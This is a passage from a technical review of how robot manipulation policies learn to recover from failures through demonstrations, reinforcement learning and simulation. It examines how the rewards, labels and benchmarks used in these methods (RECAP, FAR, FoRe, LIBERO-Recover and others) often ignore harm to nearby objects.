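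Recoveries improved, but success from ordinary starting positions, where nothing had gone wrong yet, fell from 43.9% to 14.0%. This was partly because the operator's hand controller produced slower motions and many runs hit the time limit. A copy trained on an equal mix of takeovers and demonstrations did better from ordinary starts, at 27.5%, but recovered less often, at 45.3%. RaC keeps the full demonstrations in its training set, and its success rates come from ordinary starts, so they already include any such loss. The FailPoint-X figures come from one operator and one training run per copy. They are still a good reason to retest the normal task whenever someone adds recoveries to a policy, because a robot that recovers more often may also fail more often to begin with.

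Developers can also keep recoveries out of the task policy. *Recova* trains a second policy that responds only to recovery instructions, such as "push the stuck ring down". A vision-language model monitors the robot and calls the second policy when the scene needs repair. If that policy has no suitable recovery, or the recovery fails, a person demonstrates one. On four real-robot tasks, several rounds of data collection raised the task policy's average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%, and adding the recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. This design helps an approver because every learned recovery has a name and appears in a list that a person can read. However, the names describe only the purpose of each motion, not how hard the robot pushes.

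### The arithmetic of trying again

Hu and colleagues explain RaC's results mainly by the chance to try again. If one attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.4$, two attempts raise the chance of success to $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$, three to 78.4% and five to 92.2%. The gain from retrying compounds across the steps of a long task. A task with five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds only 33% of the time ($0.8^5$). With one retry per step, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole task 82%.

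Between attempts, the robot has to return to a position from which it can try again. If it manages this with probability $r$, the formula becomes

$$P_k = p \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \big(r(1-p)\big)^i.$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $r = 0.9$, three attempts give a 73% chance of success, and no number of attempts raises it above 87%. Hu and colleagues expect $r$ to be high after little training, because the robot can return to any of many earlier positions, whereas it has to insert the hanger into the collar precisely. This argument is weaker when a failure changes the objects. If a gripper tips over a cup and withdraws, the cup is still on its side at the next attempt.

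Both formulas assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Suppose that half of the shirts lie in a position where $p = 0.8$ and the other half in a position where the robot never succeeds. The average chance on the first attempt is still 40%, but three attempts now give 49.6% instead of 78.4%, and no number of attempts gives more than 50%. Real failures often follow this pattern, because a policy given nearly the same images tends to repeat the same mistake, as a later section shows. The formulas also leave out harm, which can add up over the attempts.

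### More recoveries and more success

Hu and colleagues also report that success rises linearly with the number of recoveries per rollout. For each training round, they counted the recoveries in the successful test rollouts and plotted the average against that round's success rate. They compare the result with language models that solve more problems when they write longer chains of reasoning.

This doesn't prove that more retries cause more success. The policies in later rounds had trained on more recoveries, but also on more corrections and more of the robot's own successes, and any of these could have raised the success rate. The count also leaves out failed rollouts, such as one in which the robot tried eight times and then dropped the shirt, so the plot can't show how often long series of retries end in failure. The relationship also may not hold for a single policy, since a rollout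 with many recoveries is one in which a lot went wrong. A more precise gripper would probably raise the success rate while lowering the number of recoveries.

A more direct experiment would start one finished policy many times from the same failures, allowing no retries in some runs and up to one, two or three in others. The difference in success rate between these groups would be the effect of the retries.

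Hu and colleagues also compared how long successful rollouts took in the simulated assembly task. RaC's took longest because they included recoveries, while the policy trained only on full demonstrations usually succeeded quickly or not at all. In its one long successful rollout, this policy never backed off from a failed insertion, and the arms kept pressing with excessive force until the part went in. One simulated case is not enough to tell how common this is. But the rollout counted as a success, and the success rate doesn't distinguish it from a clean insertion. On a real robot, the same behavior could crack the part or the fixture that holds it.

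### Staging failures in simulation

Takeovers require an operator for every failure, and the robot has to come close to failing on real objects. Simulation software can produce thousands of failures without breaking anything. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) does this for three simple tasks in which a robot picks up, pushes or stacks cubes.

The simulator's motion planner normally moves the arm through a series of poses, $A \to B \to C \to D$. FailSafe shifts one of them by a random amount, up to 0.1 (presumably in meters) in position or 1 radian in rotation, or it freezes the arm for a while. If the task then fails, the software looks for a way back. It pairs a pose $P_d$ from the failed motion with a pose $P_c$ from the correct one. The candidate correction is the difference between them,

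$$\Delta A = P_c - P_d,$$

a list of seven numbers that covers position, rotation and the gripper. To verify it, the simulator runs the task again as $A \to P_d \to P_c \to B \to C \to D$ and keeps the correction only if the task now succeeds. This process produced 131,000 pairs of a failure and a correction.

Lin and colleagues used these pairs to train a separate vision-language model rather than the manipulation policies themselves. This model takes control every ten steps, checks for a failure and makes a correction if it finds one. With its help, the average success rate of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, rose from 14.7% to 37.3% on the three tasks. Stronger policies gained less. OpenVLA-OFT went from 90.7% to 98.7%, or six more successes in 75 runs, and π0-FAST went from 78.7% to 82.7%, or three more. The method corrects only the arm's motion. Lin and colleagues note that it can't yet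 repair errors in the state of an object, such as a cube that has fallen off the stack.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, cover both kinds of error. They presented the method at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, and it produces separate data for "Retry" and "Reset". Retry is for cases where the objects are fine but the arm is somewhere unusual. Like Peng and colleagues, they suspect that policies read progress off the arm's position. Their remedy is to make the arm's position uninformative. The software composes a task from short human recordings $m_1, \dots, m_N$ and puts a detour before each one, made up of a random movement $w_i$ and a return $b_i$:

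$$w_1,\, b_1,\, m_1, \quad w_2,\, b_2,\, m_2, \quad \dots, \quad w_N,\, b_N,\, m_N.$$

The arm moves randomly by up to half a meter and 45° in $w_i$, then returns in $b_i$ to where the next recording begins. The policy is trained on the return and the action that follows, but not on the random movement, which it shouldn't imitate. It learns to continue from almost any arm position, and therefore to try again after a missed grasp, even if the Retry data contain no failed grasps.

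Reset handles objects left in the wrong state, such as a toppled cup or a coffee pod stuck in its holder. Zhao and colleagues run the policy for hundreds of episodes and use Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to identify from videos of the failures which object to reset and when things went wrong. The simulator restores that moment, and a person demonstrates the repair 20 times for each object. Software then expands these demonstrations to 500 by moving the objects to new places and adding detours. Each repair is learned as a small set of additional weights, which the system loads when a monitoring model detects that the repair is needed.

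FLARE averaged 84.0% success across nine simulated tasks, compared with 72.2% for π0.5, the model it builds on. On the four tasks also tested without Reset, π0.5 averaged 60.5%, Retry alone 70% and the full system 73.5%, so most of the gain came from Retry. The robot reset the lid of a coffee machine in 84% of tests, but the coffee pod in only 24%. On a real arm, with 40 trials per task, success rose from 62.5% to 75% at stacking three blocks (five more successes) and from 45% to 55% at inserting a U-shaped block (four more).

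### Whether anyone checks for harm

Each method uses some test to decide when a person steps in or which recordings enter the training data. Most of these tests cover the task but not the robot's effects on its surroundings.

| Method | What the operator or filter checks | Is harm to the surroundings among the checks? |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (driving) | The driver judges whether the car is in a safe situation | Yes, as the reason for taking over |
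| RaC | The operator judges whether failure is near, whether the robot is back in a familiar state and whether the step is complete | Not explicitly |
| FailPoint-X | The simulator confirms that the task succeeded and the recording is intact; the operator may discard a success | No |
| Recova | A vision-language model compares the scene with the first images and judges whether the task can resume | Only if the damage is visible and would prevent another attempt |
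| FailSafe | The simulator confirms that the failed task now succeeds | No |
| FLARE | Gemini judges whether the failure needs a retry or a reset, and which object to reset | No |

Methods with a "no" in the last column can still include precautions against damage. RaC's operators can see the table and presumably avoid damaging it, and its arm controller includes real-time collision avoidance. FailSafe limits the choice of corrective poses so that the gripper is less likely to hit the object it is reaching for. But these precautions depend on the operator's habits or on how the motion is generated, and none of them rejects a recording afterward. If an operator grips the blue mug by pushing it against the glass behind it, the step is complete and RaC keeps the recording. It would also keep a rollout like the one with excessive force if the operator let the robot finish, because every success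 without a takeover enters the training set whole.

FLARE computes its return motions by plain interpolation, without a planner to check for obstacles, so the arm moves in a straight line while it turns. Zhao and colleagues accept that some of the resulting trajectories are invalid, because they think the variety outweighs the noise. This seems reasonable in a nearly empty simulated scene, but on a crowded kitchen counter, a policy that has learned to return in a straight line may hit whatever is in the way. The supplement to *FLARE* states that all recovery actions must obey predefined safety constraints, but it doesn't describe any. Its prompt for detecting failures in an assembly task covers only whether two of the blocks are tilted, stuck or lying on the desk.

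In simulation, a harm check would be easy to add. FailSafe already runs every correction to the end, and the simulator can provide each object's position and the contact forces. The filter could reject any run that moves an object outside the task more than a centimeter or two, or in which a contact force exceeds a limit. FailSafe's three cube tasks would first need other objects on the table. On real robots, operators could mark recoveries that they wouldn't want repeated. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, already treats human interventions as mixed in quality rather than all worth imitating.

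Such a filter would only remove bad examples. Imitation teaches a policy what to do but doesn't penalize anything else, so a policy that learned in pretraining to push one object against another may still do so after a failure.

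## Training recoveries by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy attempts the task many times and receives a reward for each attempt. Training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely and actions that led to low rewards less likely. The reward usually depends on the result, so the policy can learn a recovery that nobody demonstrated, as long as the recovery happens during practice and leads to success.

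Suppose the gripper has just closed on air in front of the blue mug. In most practice runs, the arm continues to the shelf empty, and the run scores 0. In a few runs, random variation in the motion opens the gripper, the arm reaches again, and the run scores 1. Those runs score above the average from that situation, so training makes reopening more likely. With enough practice, it becomes the usual response to a miss. This works only if the episode continues after the miss and the policy already reopens the gripper occasionally. If a policy always stays stuck with its gripper closed, as the BEHAVIOR winner's policy tended to, training has no successful recoveries to reinforce.

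### QT-Opt and the value of a second reach

Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) showed this on real robots at Google in *QT-Opt*. Over several months, seven arms made about 580,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if the gripper held an object above a set height at the end and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for every step to encourage speed. The final policy succeeded in 96% of grasps on objects it had not practiced with.

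The robot chose its motions with a network that estimated $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Training pushed these estimates toward

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The maximum explains why recovery pays. After a miss, the best available action is usually another good reach, so the situation keeps most of its value and the miss costs only time.

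Kalashnikov and colleagues reported that the policy learned to regrasp, to push objects apart before gripping one, and to respond when something disturbed the object. The reward didn't depend on which object the robot lifted, how hard it squeezed, or what happened to the other objects. Such a reward was reasonable for a bin of objects the researchers expected the robot to jumble, but it would be unsuitable for a kitchen counter.

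### RECAP: practice for a vision-language-action model

Physical Intelligence has since applied reinforcement learning to a full VLA. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, in *π\*0.6*, a 2026 conference paper, describe a method called RECAP, which combines demonstrations, expert corrections and the robot's own practice. It works as follows:

1. The team trains a value function, a network that predicts future reward from camera images and the instruction, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It then pretrains the policy on the same recordings, with a label on each action that depends on the value function. The company calls this offline reinforcement learning because the robot doesn't practice yet.
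2. The team fine-tunes the policy on demonstrations of one task.
3. The robot practices that task. People label each run as a success or a failure, and in some runs an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
4. The team retrains the value function and the policy on all the data for the task, and may then repeat the practice. Both networks restart from their pretrained versions each time, which helps to avoid drift.

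The reward at step $t$ of a run that ends at step $T$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the run succeeded}, \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the run failed}, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with a large constant $C_{\text{fail}}$. In a run that will succeed, the value $V(o_t)$ therefore estimates how many steps remain, with a minus sign. The advantage of an action compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what the value function expected:

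$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Amin and colleagues show a laundry run in which the robot's left arm swings up and crumples a folded shirt, which the robot then folds again. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot was 100 steps from finishing before the swing and 600 steps from finishing 50 steps later. The swing's advantage is $-50 - 600 + 100 = -550$. If the robot then works efficiently and is 450 steps from finishing after another 50 steps, the advantage of that stretch is $-50 - 450 + 600 = +100$, so the recovery gets credit even though the run included a serious mistake.

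If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the training example includes the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy learns from both kinds, and during deployment the robot always runs with the positive label. RECAP can keep failed runs because they teach the policy what negative actions look like. Expert corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function estimates, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators can't guarantee the best possible behavior. As in RaC, a correction that harms the surroundings can therefore be treated as a good example.

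The team tested RECAP with two-armed robots on laundry folding, cardboard box assembly and espresso making, which take 5 to 15 minutes per task. When the team added practice and corrections, throughput, the number of successful runs per hour, more than doubled on espresso and on the most varied laundry, and the failure rate on those tasks fell by about half. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the most varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

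For T-shirts and shorts, the team used no human corrections during two rounds of practice, so any recoveries that improved did so through the robots' own experience. Four robots collected 300 runs per round, and throughput rose by 50% overall. But throughput also rises when a robot makes fewer mistakes or moves faster, so the increase doesn't show how much came from recoveries. Amin and colleagues call their approach to exploration relatively naive because it relies on randomness in the policy and on human interventions to find new solutions. Much as with the regrasps of the BEHAVIOR policy, practice probably selects and combines motions the robot could already make more than it creates new ones.

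The reward depends only on success and time. People judge success by criteria such as the quality of a fold, or whether a box is damaged and how stably it is stacked. Damage to the box can therefore lower the reward, but damage to something beside it does so only if the person labeling the run treats it as a failure. The time penalty can also favor rough recoveries. If a reward step is one control cycle, at 50 cycles per second, a robot that saves two seconds by shoving an object aside instead of reaching around it earns 100 more units of reward.

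### How π0.7 uses failed runs

π0.7, from April 2026, inherits some of this practice without doing any reinforcement learning on a new task. Ai and colleagues trained it on failed demonstrations, successful ones with many mistakes, and runs by earlier models, including data from the RECAP training. Plain imitation would average good and bad behavior together, so the team attached three kinds of information to the recordings: the length of the run, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a human label on segments in which the robot made a mistake, such as a missed grasp.

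At run time, π0.7's prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed matching roughly the fastest 15% of runs for that task. Without task-specific training, π0.7 was competitive with the separate RECAP policies and had higher throughput on box building and the hardest laundry. Versions trained without the labels, or without the recordings of earlier models, did worse on all four tasks in the comparison, mostly in throughput.

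The mistake label applies to a segment, so a good regrasp after a miss can be labeled free of mistakes. The quality score applies to the whole run, so a run with several misses probably scores low however well the robot recovers. Asking for quality 5 may therefore favor motions from runs that never needed a recovery. A toppled glass affects the labels only if the annotators lower the score or mark a mistake because of it.

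### Training on the failure itself

RECAP improves the whole task. Three newer methods concentrate on what happens after something goes wrong, and they differ in when the policy learns.

RePO-VLA learns from recorded failures before deployment. Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, attach a value between 0 and 1 to every moment of a recording. Successful runs and effective recoveries get 1, and the drift that led to the trouble gets 0. A failed run often begins well, so its early part keeps some value. At time $t$ of a failed run of length $T$, the label is

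$$v_t = V(\tau_{\text{fail}})\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)^3,$$

where $V(\tau_{\text{fail}})$ measures how closely a video of the run resembles successful ones. Halfway through, the label is down to an eighth of that value. The policy learns to imitate every recording given its label, and the deployed robot always asks for a value of 1. This is imitation with labels, since the policy doesn't practice against a reward.

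The paper's headline result is a rise in success from 20% to 75% when a person disturbs the robot. It comes from ten trials each of two real tasks, pouring water and folding a towel, with four times the initial amount of recovery data. With the initial amount, average success over four tasks rose only from 20% to 30%, and a simpler version without value labels reached 37.5%. The best evidence for the labels comes from towel folding, where, with the same enlarged dataset, the policy succeeded under disturbance 20% of the time without labels and 70% with them. Liufu and colleagues also tested their own reproduction of RECAP's offline component, with twice the initial recovery data. It averaged 60% under disturbance and RePO-VLA averaged 65%, a difference of one trial in 20.

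FAR learns during the task. Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, let a robot fail, return its arm to the starting position, and leave the objects where they are. A value function then looks for the action chunks most likely to have caused the failure. For a chunk of $H$ steps it computes

$$\Delta V_t = V(s_{t+H}) - V(s_t)$$

and picks out the largest drops. The policy proposes alternatives at those moments, the system selects the ones with the highest estimated value, and ten training steps make them more likely than the failed chunks. The robot then tries again, with small random changes to its motion. In one simulated run the gripper had pushed a can away on contact, and after the update it grasped the can on the second attempt.

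Hao and colleagues report an average gain of 17.6 percentage points in simulation, but this compares up to five attempts with one. Most of the gain comes from repeating the unchanged policy. On one set of six tasks, success was 47.0% with a single attempt, 59.1% with plain retries and 63.4% with FAR. In the RoboMimic simulation, the figures were 52.2%, 64.9% and 70.9%. The adaptation therefore adds about four to six points over plain retries.

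FAR raises an unusual problem for an approver because the policy that makes the third attempt is no longer the one that was tested. A filter keeps the alternatives at a moderate distance from the failed action, and the paper labels the remaining set "safe" in its notation. However, that distance measures the difference between lists of motor commands, not how close the arm comes to a glass. Hao and colleagues write that exploration during recovery needs more work on safety.

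FoRe, from November 2026, trains a separate policy for the retry. Peng and colleagues detect the failed grasp with the force rule described earlier. To train the response, they put the arm where it would be early in transport, leave the object in its original place, and let the policy try several times from that same start. Each attempt ends with a lift test. The reward $R_i$ is 1 if the force on the gripper stays steady above its no-load level while the arm rises, and 0 if it drops away. With $\bar{R}$ as the average reward of the group, attempt $i$ has the advantage

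$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all attempts in a group succeed or all fail, the group provides no learning signal.

In a simulation ablation, retrying and training a policy specifically for retries each improved success. With the smaller of two VLAs, the system succeeded 76.2% of the time without retries, 82.4% when it retried with the ordinary grasping policy, and 87.6% when it used the specially trained retry policy. On a real arm with a suction gripper, the full system raised π0.5's average success from 48.3% to 70.0%.

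Because the object starts in its original place, the retry policy trains on clean misses but not on misses that knock a bottle over. The lift test measures load without identifying the object, so if the gripper picked up the glass instead of the mug, the force would stay steady and the attempt would earn a reward of 1.

### Dr. Grasp-RL and the share of second attempts

The clearest count of learned regrasps comes from a simulated hand with 12 finger joints on a robot arm. Xu, Sun and Zou (2026), in *Dr. Grasp-RL*, reward the height of the object and almost nothing else. If $h_t$ is how far the object has risen in centimeters, the reward for a step that doesn't end in failure is

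$$r_t = \min\big(1, \max(0, h_t/20)\big) + b_t.$$

The first term grows from 0 to 1 as the object rises by 20 centimeters. The episode ends in success when the object stays raised by at least 18 centimeters for more than two seconds. The bonus $b_t$ is 0 until then. On success it equals $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps remaining and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the policy doesn't lose reward by finishing early. The reward has no term for the pose of the hand, the contact forces or the kind of grasp.

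Training starts with the hand close to a workable grasp, using 418 objects and 9,036 such starting configurations, and gradually moves the start further away. A version that replaced the near-grasp starts with more detailed geometric rewards succeeded less than 10% of the time on test objects. A reward for lifting can reinforce regrasping, but the policy first has to reach situations in which lifting works.

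Xu and colleagues trained a "teacher" policy using information available only in simulation, then trained a "student" policy to imitate it using inputs available on a real robot. They define an attempt as starting when a finger touches the object and ending when the fingers have lost contact for 0.3 seconds. On 5,031 test objects, 14.1% of the teacher's successes and 19.4% of the student's came after the first attempt. The share was at most 0.8% for the three comparable earlier methods that also controlled an arm.

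A larger share isn't better in itself, since the student also missed more often at first. The teacher succeeded in 92.1% of episodes overall and the student in 88.1%, which implies that the teacher rescued about 62% of the episodes its first attempt hadn't solved and the student about 59%. RobustDexGrasp, the earlier method with the 0.8% share, rescued about 1%. The earlier methods kept their own rules for starting and ending an episode, so part of the gap may reflect fewer chances to retry. Without the arm, two of them regrasped more often, in 6% to 7% of their successes.

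Reinforcement learning can also teach a robot to respond too strongly to disturbances. In *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso*, Johnson, Alessi and colleagues (2025) used it to train a robot with two soft arms to lift large boxes, with a simple hand-designed motion as a guide. The policy succeeded in 88% of hardware trials and learned to regrasp, which it could not have copied from the guiding motion. It also made what the researchers call aggressive overcorrections when disturbed.

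### What each reward leaves out

The table covers rewards as well as the labels that do a similar job in π0.7 and RePO-VLA.

| Method | What earns a high score or label | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt | An object in the raised gripper, in few steps | Which object it is, grip force, and the state of the other objects |
| RECAP | Success as people judge it, in little time | Harm on the way, unless the person counts it as failure |
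| π0.7 | A fast run with a high quality score and no marked mistakes | Harm that annotators don't mark or score |
| RePO-VLA | Being part of a success or an effective recovery | What the recovery did to other objects |
| FAR | Success of the attempt, with value estimates to locate mistakes | Damage that doesn't make the task harder |
| FoRe | A steady load on the gripper during the lift | Which object it is, and anything the retry disturbed |
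| Dr. Grasp-RL | The height of the object, and holding it there | Grip force, contact with the surroundings, and neighboring objects |

In the mug example, suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 if it lifts the mug after the first miss. During practice, the policy makes four retries from the same start. In the first, it reaches further forward and lifts the mug. In the second, it drags the mug closer by the handle and lifts it. In the third, it pushes the mug against the glass, knocking the glass over, and then lifts the mug. In the fourth, it misses again.

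The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.75. Under FoRe's formula, each of the first three retries has an advantage of $+0.25$, and the miss has $-0.75$. Training therefore reinforces the retry that knocked over the glass as much as the clean regrasp. If the glass keeps the mug from sliding away, pushing the mug against it could succeed more often than reaching for a mug that stands free, and training may even come to favor it. A later section discusses measurements of how often trained policies reach the goal in such ways.

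### Putting the harm into the score

Nothing forces a developer to reward only the lifted mug. The simplest remedy is a penalty $\lambda$ for disturbing the glass:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{mug lifted}] - \lambda\, \mathbf{1}[\text{glass disturbed}].$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the four retries score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is now 0.5, so the third retry has an advantage of $-0.5$ and training makes it less likely.

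If the penalty is too small, training will still favor a harmful behavior that succeeds more often. Suppose pushing against the glass lifts the mug 90% of the time and knocks the glass over 10% of the time, while a free reach succeeds 70% of the time without touching the glass. The average reward is $0.9 - 0.1\lambda$ for pushing and 0.7 for the free reach, so pushing has the higher reward when $\lambda$ is below 2. On a real robot, the developer also needs a camera system or a person to detect the disturbance. None of the reward and label definitions above includes a term for other objects, so these methods provide no evidence of how well such a penalty would work.

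One of FAR's experiments suggests that penalizing failed actions is not enough on its own. When Hao and colleagues updated the policy only to avoid failed actions, without showing it better ones, average success over six test settings was 61.3%, compared with 68.3% for plain retries with no update and 74.9% for the full method. A developer who penalizes the push against the glass should probably also include gentler retries that work in the robot's practice.

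The evidence for human labels is better. In one RECAP experiment, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centered and faced up. The team started each run with the shirt in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 practice runs each, with no expert corrections, the policy met the stricter standard 97% of the time. Practice can remove a specific unwanted behavior if people label it a failure, and a success criterion could also require that the glass stay standing.

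If labelers also marked runs as failures when the robot knocked over an object that wasn't part of the task, the value function could help locate the harm within the run. Amin and colleagues show a similar case involving the target object, in which the robot opens a refrigerator and tips over the water filter it was supposed to take out, and the advantage turns negative at the mistake. With the added labels, the value function could learn that a fallen glass predicts failure, and the motion that knocked it over would then get a negative advantage.

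This depends on labelers noticing the harm and on the harm occurring often enough during practice. A person who checks only the end of a run will notice a glass on its side, but will miss that the robot squeezed a glass hard if the glass is still standing. If a recovery breaks a glass in 1% of runs, 600 runs contain about six examples, and each example requires breaking a glass.

Developers can also filter practice runs for harm, as the previous section suggested for recordings, or use a method like RePO-VLA to keep the harmful runs but assign them a low value. This teaches the policy to distinguish harmful recoveries from harmless ones, which filtering can't do. When Liufu and colleagues added whole recovery recordings to the towel task's training data without separating the mistakes from the corrections, success in undisturbed trials fell from 40% to 0%.

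Their labels concern progress on the task, so we can only assume that labels for harm would work equally well. Even for progress, the labels give only partial control. The same towel-folding policy succeeded in 22 of 30 trials when conditioned on a value of 1, and in 14 of 30 when conditioned on 0. A robot that has learned to treat the push against the glass as low-value may therefore still do it occasionally.

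## Testing what a policy does after a failure

A policy's success rate from ordinary starts is a poor guide to how well it recovers. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two for six policies on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. All six succeeded in at least 85% of runs from ordinary starts, but when they started partway through a task that had gone wrong, the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 64.4%. UnifoLM's success rate fell from 98.8% to 48.0%.

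A recovery rate isn't enough for an approver, because it counts a push against the glass the same as a clean regrasp. A test also has to record what the robot did.

### The test procedure

A test of recoveries can follow these steps:

1. Define each kind of failure in measurable terms before the first run. Naouali, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VLCP*, where a vision-language model controls a simulated arm by writing code, count a failed grasp when the gripper is closed within 13 cm of the object and the object is still on the surface.
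2. Run the policy on the tasks it is meant to do, and save the state of the scene at regular intervals.
3. Mark every failure in these runs, including failures in runs that succeeded in the end.
4. Restart the policy from just after each failure several times, with a fresh time limit.
5. Record what the robot does after each restart and whether it reaches the goal.

Including successful runs in step 3 matters because benchmarks tend to leave them out. Li and colleagues took natural failures from failed runs, and their annotators discarded a failure if the policy later got back on track. This suits a benchmark of hard cases, but it removes the failures the policy already handles, which best show its unscripted recoveries.

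Researchers can restart a policy from a failure in several ways. In LIBERO-Recover, Liu and colleagues load a saved simulator state. Li and colleagues reset the task and replay the robot's original actions up to the failure. They keep the scenario only if the gripper and the objects end up within 2 mm of where they were in the original run and the last five camera images are nearly identical to the originals. On a real robot, people have to arrange the scene by hand. *EgoRecovery* (2026) starts one task with a disk near its groove but not seated in it, and another with the two arms holding a brush and a tube after a failed insertion.

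The policy in *EgoRecovery* receives only its usual observations, with no signal that something has gone wrong. Other tests should also withhold that signal unless the deployed robot has a failure detector. If a policy has memory, the tester should also restore the images from before the failure. Li and colleagues start every policy with an empty history, which could hide the benefits of memory.

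### Natural and injected failures

A good policy may need hundreds of runs to produce enough failures on its own, so many researchers cause failures deliberately. Liufu and colleagues hold the gripper open for 30 frames, about one second, just as the robot starts to grasp. They divide each trial into normal, error and recovery phases, and the recovery phase is supposed to begin only after a check confirms that the robot is in trouble.

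Under this disturbance, π0.5's average success on ten simulated tasks fell from 27.4% to 15.0%. Most of the remaining successes came from opening a laptop, where its success rate rose from 52% to 64%, and pressing a stapler, where it fell from 60% to 58%. A robot can probably do both without a firm grip, so holding the gripper open may not have caused a failure in either task. On the other eight tasks, average success fell from about 20% to 3.5%. Testers should check for each task that the disturbance actually causes a failure.

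Injecting failures can also make recovery easier if the recovery method is told when the failure happened. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) tested a recovery method on LIBERO with injected failures. The method raised success from 56.3% to 74.0% when it knew the time of the injection, but only to 64.4% when it had to infer the time from the robot's recent motion. The lower figure is more relevant to deployment.

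RoboRecover's LIBERO test set includes three kinds of failure: 42 that occurred naturally, 127 that the researchers caused by adding random offsets to the robot's motion commands during the first 150 steps, and 31 that operators created by steering the robot into trouble and then completing the task to show that it could still be done. π0.5 recovered best from the randomly disturbed runs, at 65.0%, compared with 48.0% for Cosmos-Policy. Cosmos-Policy did better on natural failures, at 70.5%, compared with 58.1% for π0.5.

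But π0.5 caused 12 of the 42 natural failures, and Cosmos-Policy caused none. Without those 12, π0.5 recovered 69% of the time and Cosmos-Policy 62%. The ranking therefore depends on which policy's failures the test includes, so an approver should ask for results on failures that the policy under review caused. Injected failures are still useful for events too rare to wait for, such as a glass falling over, as long as the tester reports them separately.

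The choice of tasks also matters, because a recovery rate from one set of tasks may not apply to another. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) added a recovery method to three policies without retraining them. Of the three, π0-FAST had the largest reduction in failures on long tasks (48.2%) but the smallest across all four LIBERO suites (19.6%).

### LIBERO-Recover and its four levels

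Liu and colleagues published LIBERO-Recover in September 2026. It contains 2,178 failure scenarios from 130 tasks, all of which occurred while learned policies were running. A vision-language model located each failure on video and proposed what the robot would need to do to recover, and four experienced robot operators reviewed the proposals. The scenarios follow the definition of a failure state given earlier.

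Each scenario's level reflects the minimum needed to recover. The table shows how often six policies completed the task after the failure, with the four task suites weighted equally.

| Level | What the robot has to do | Example | Average success | Lowest and highest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retry | Repeat essentially the same action | The gripper missed and the object hasn't moved | 33% | 15% to 48% |
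| 2. Adapted action | Change the grip, angle or path | A moka pot has fallen on its side | 22% | 15% to 26% |
| 3. Restoring the object | Put the object back into a usable state first | A failed grasp has displaced a bowl, which must be repositioned | 14% | 10% to 16% |
| 4. Clearing the surroundings | Move or restore something that the task doesn't involve | A bowl blocks the way to a wine bottle | 3% | 0% to 5% |

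The decline is clear on average but not in every case. On tasks about spatial relations, for example, GR00T N1.5 succeeded 7.4% of the time at level one and 13.2% at level two. At level four, all six policies scored 0% on the largest suite, LIBERO-100, and the best score on any suite was 12.4%.

A policy can score low at level four and still disturb other objects. When a bowl blocked the way to the wine bottle, the robot reached for the bottle without clearing the bowl, then pushed into the bowl and moved it, which made the situation harder to repair. The level describes only what the situation requires, so a robot may also shove a neighboring glass during a level-one recovery.

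Liu and colleagues trained all six policies in a common framework on LIBERO demonstrations and changed some of the underlying models, so their scores may not apply to the original versions. Their π0, for instance, uses a Qwen vision-language model, so it isn't the policy that Physical Intelligence pretrained on a broad range of robot data. If broad training data help a policy recover, as the BEHAVIOR results suggest, the original could do better. Seven of the 16 scores for π0 are identical to those for OpenVLA-OFT, which may be a copying error. Such an error would affect the comparison between those two policies more than the overall decline.

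### What the metrics measure

For each scenario, Liu and colleagues restore the saved state and shift every loose object by up to 2 cm in each horizontal direction, so the restarts are variations on natural failures rather than exact copies. In one case, a 2 cm shift brought a bowl into contact with a bottle. The researchers run five trials with the gripper open and five with it closed, each lasting at most 520 control steps, or 26 seconds.

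The main metric is the recovery success rate. If $y_i$ is 1 when trial $i$ reaches the original goal and 0 otherwise, then over $N$ trials

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

Recovery degradation compares performance before the failure, $M_{\text{pre}}$, with performance after it, $M_{\text{post}}$:

$$\text{RD} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{post}} + \epsilon}{M_{\text{pre}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. On the spatial tasks, average success fell from 15.0% before the failure to 6.7% after it, so RD is about 55%. The 15.0% is surprisingly low, since both GR00T and OpenVLA-OFT succeed more than 90% of the time on these tasks from ordinary starts. Many runs may already have been off course before anyone could see a failure.

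Recovery consistency measures how much the recovery rate $R_k$ varies between tasks:

$$\text{RC} = 1 - \text{Std}_k(R_k).$$

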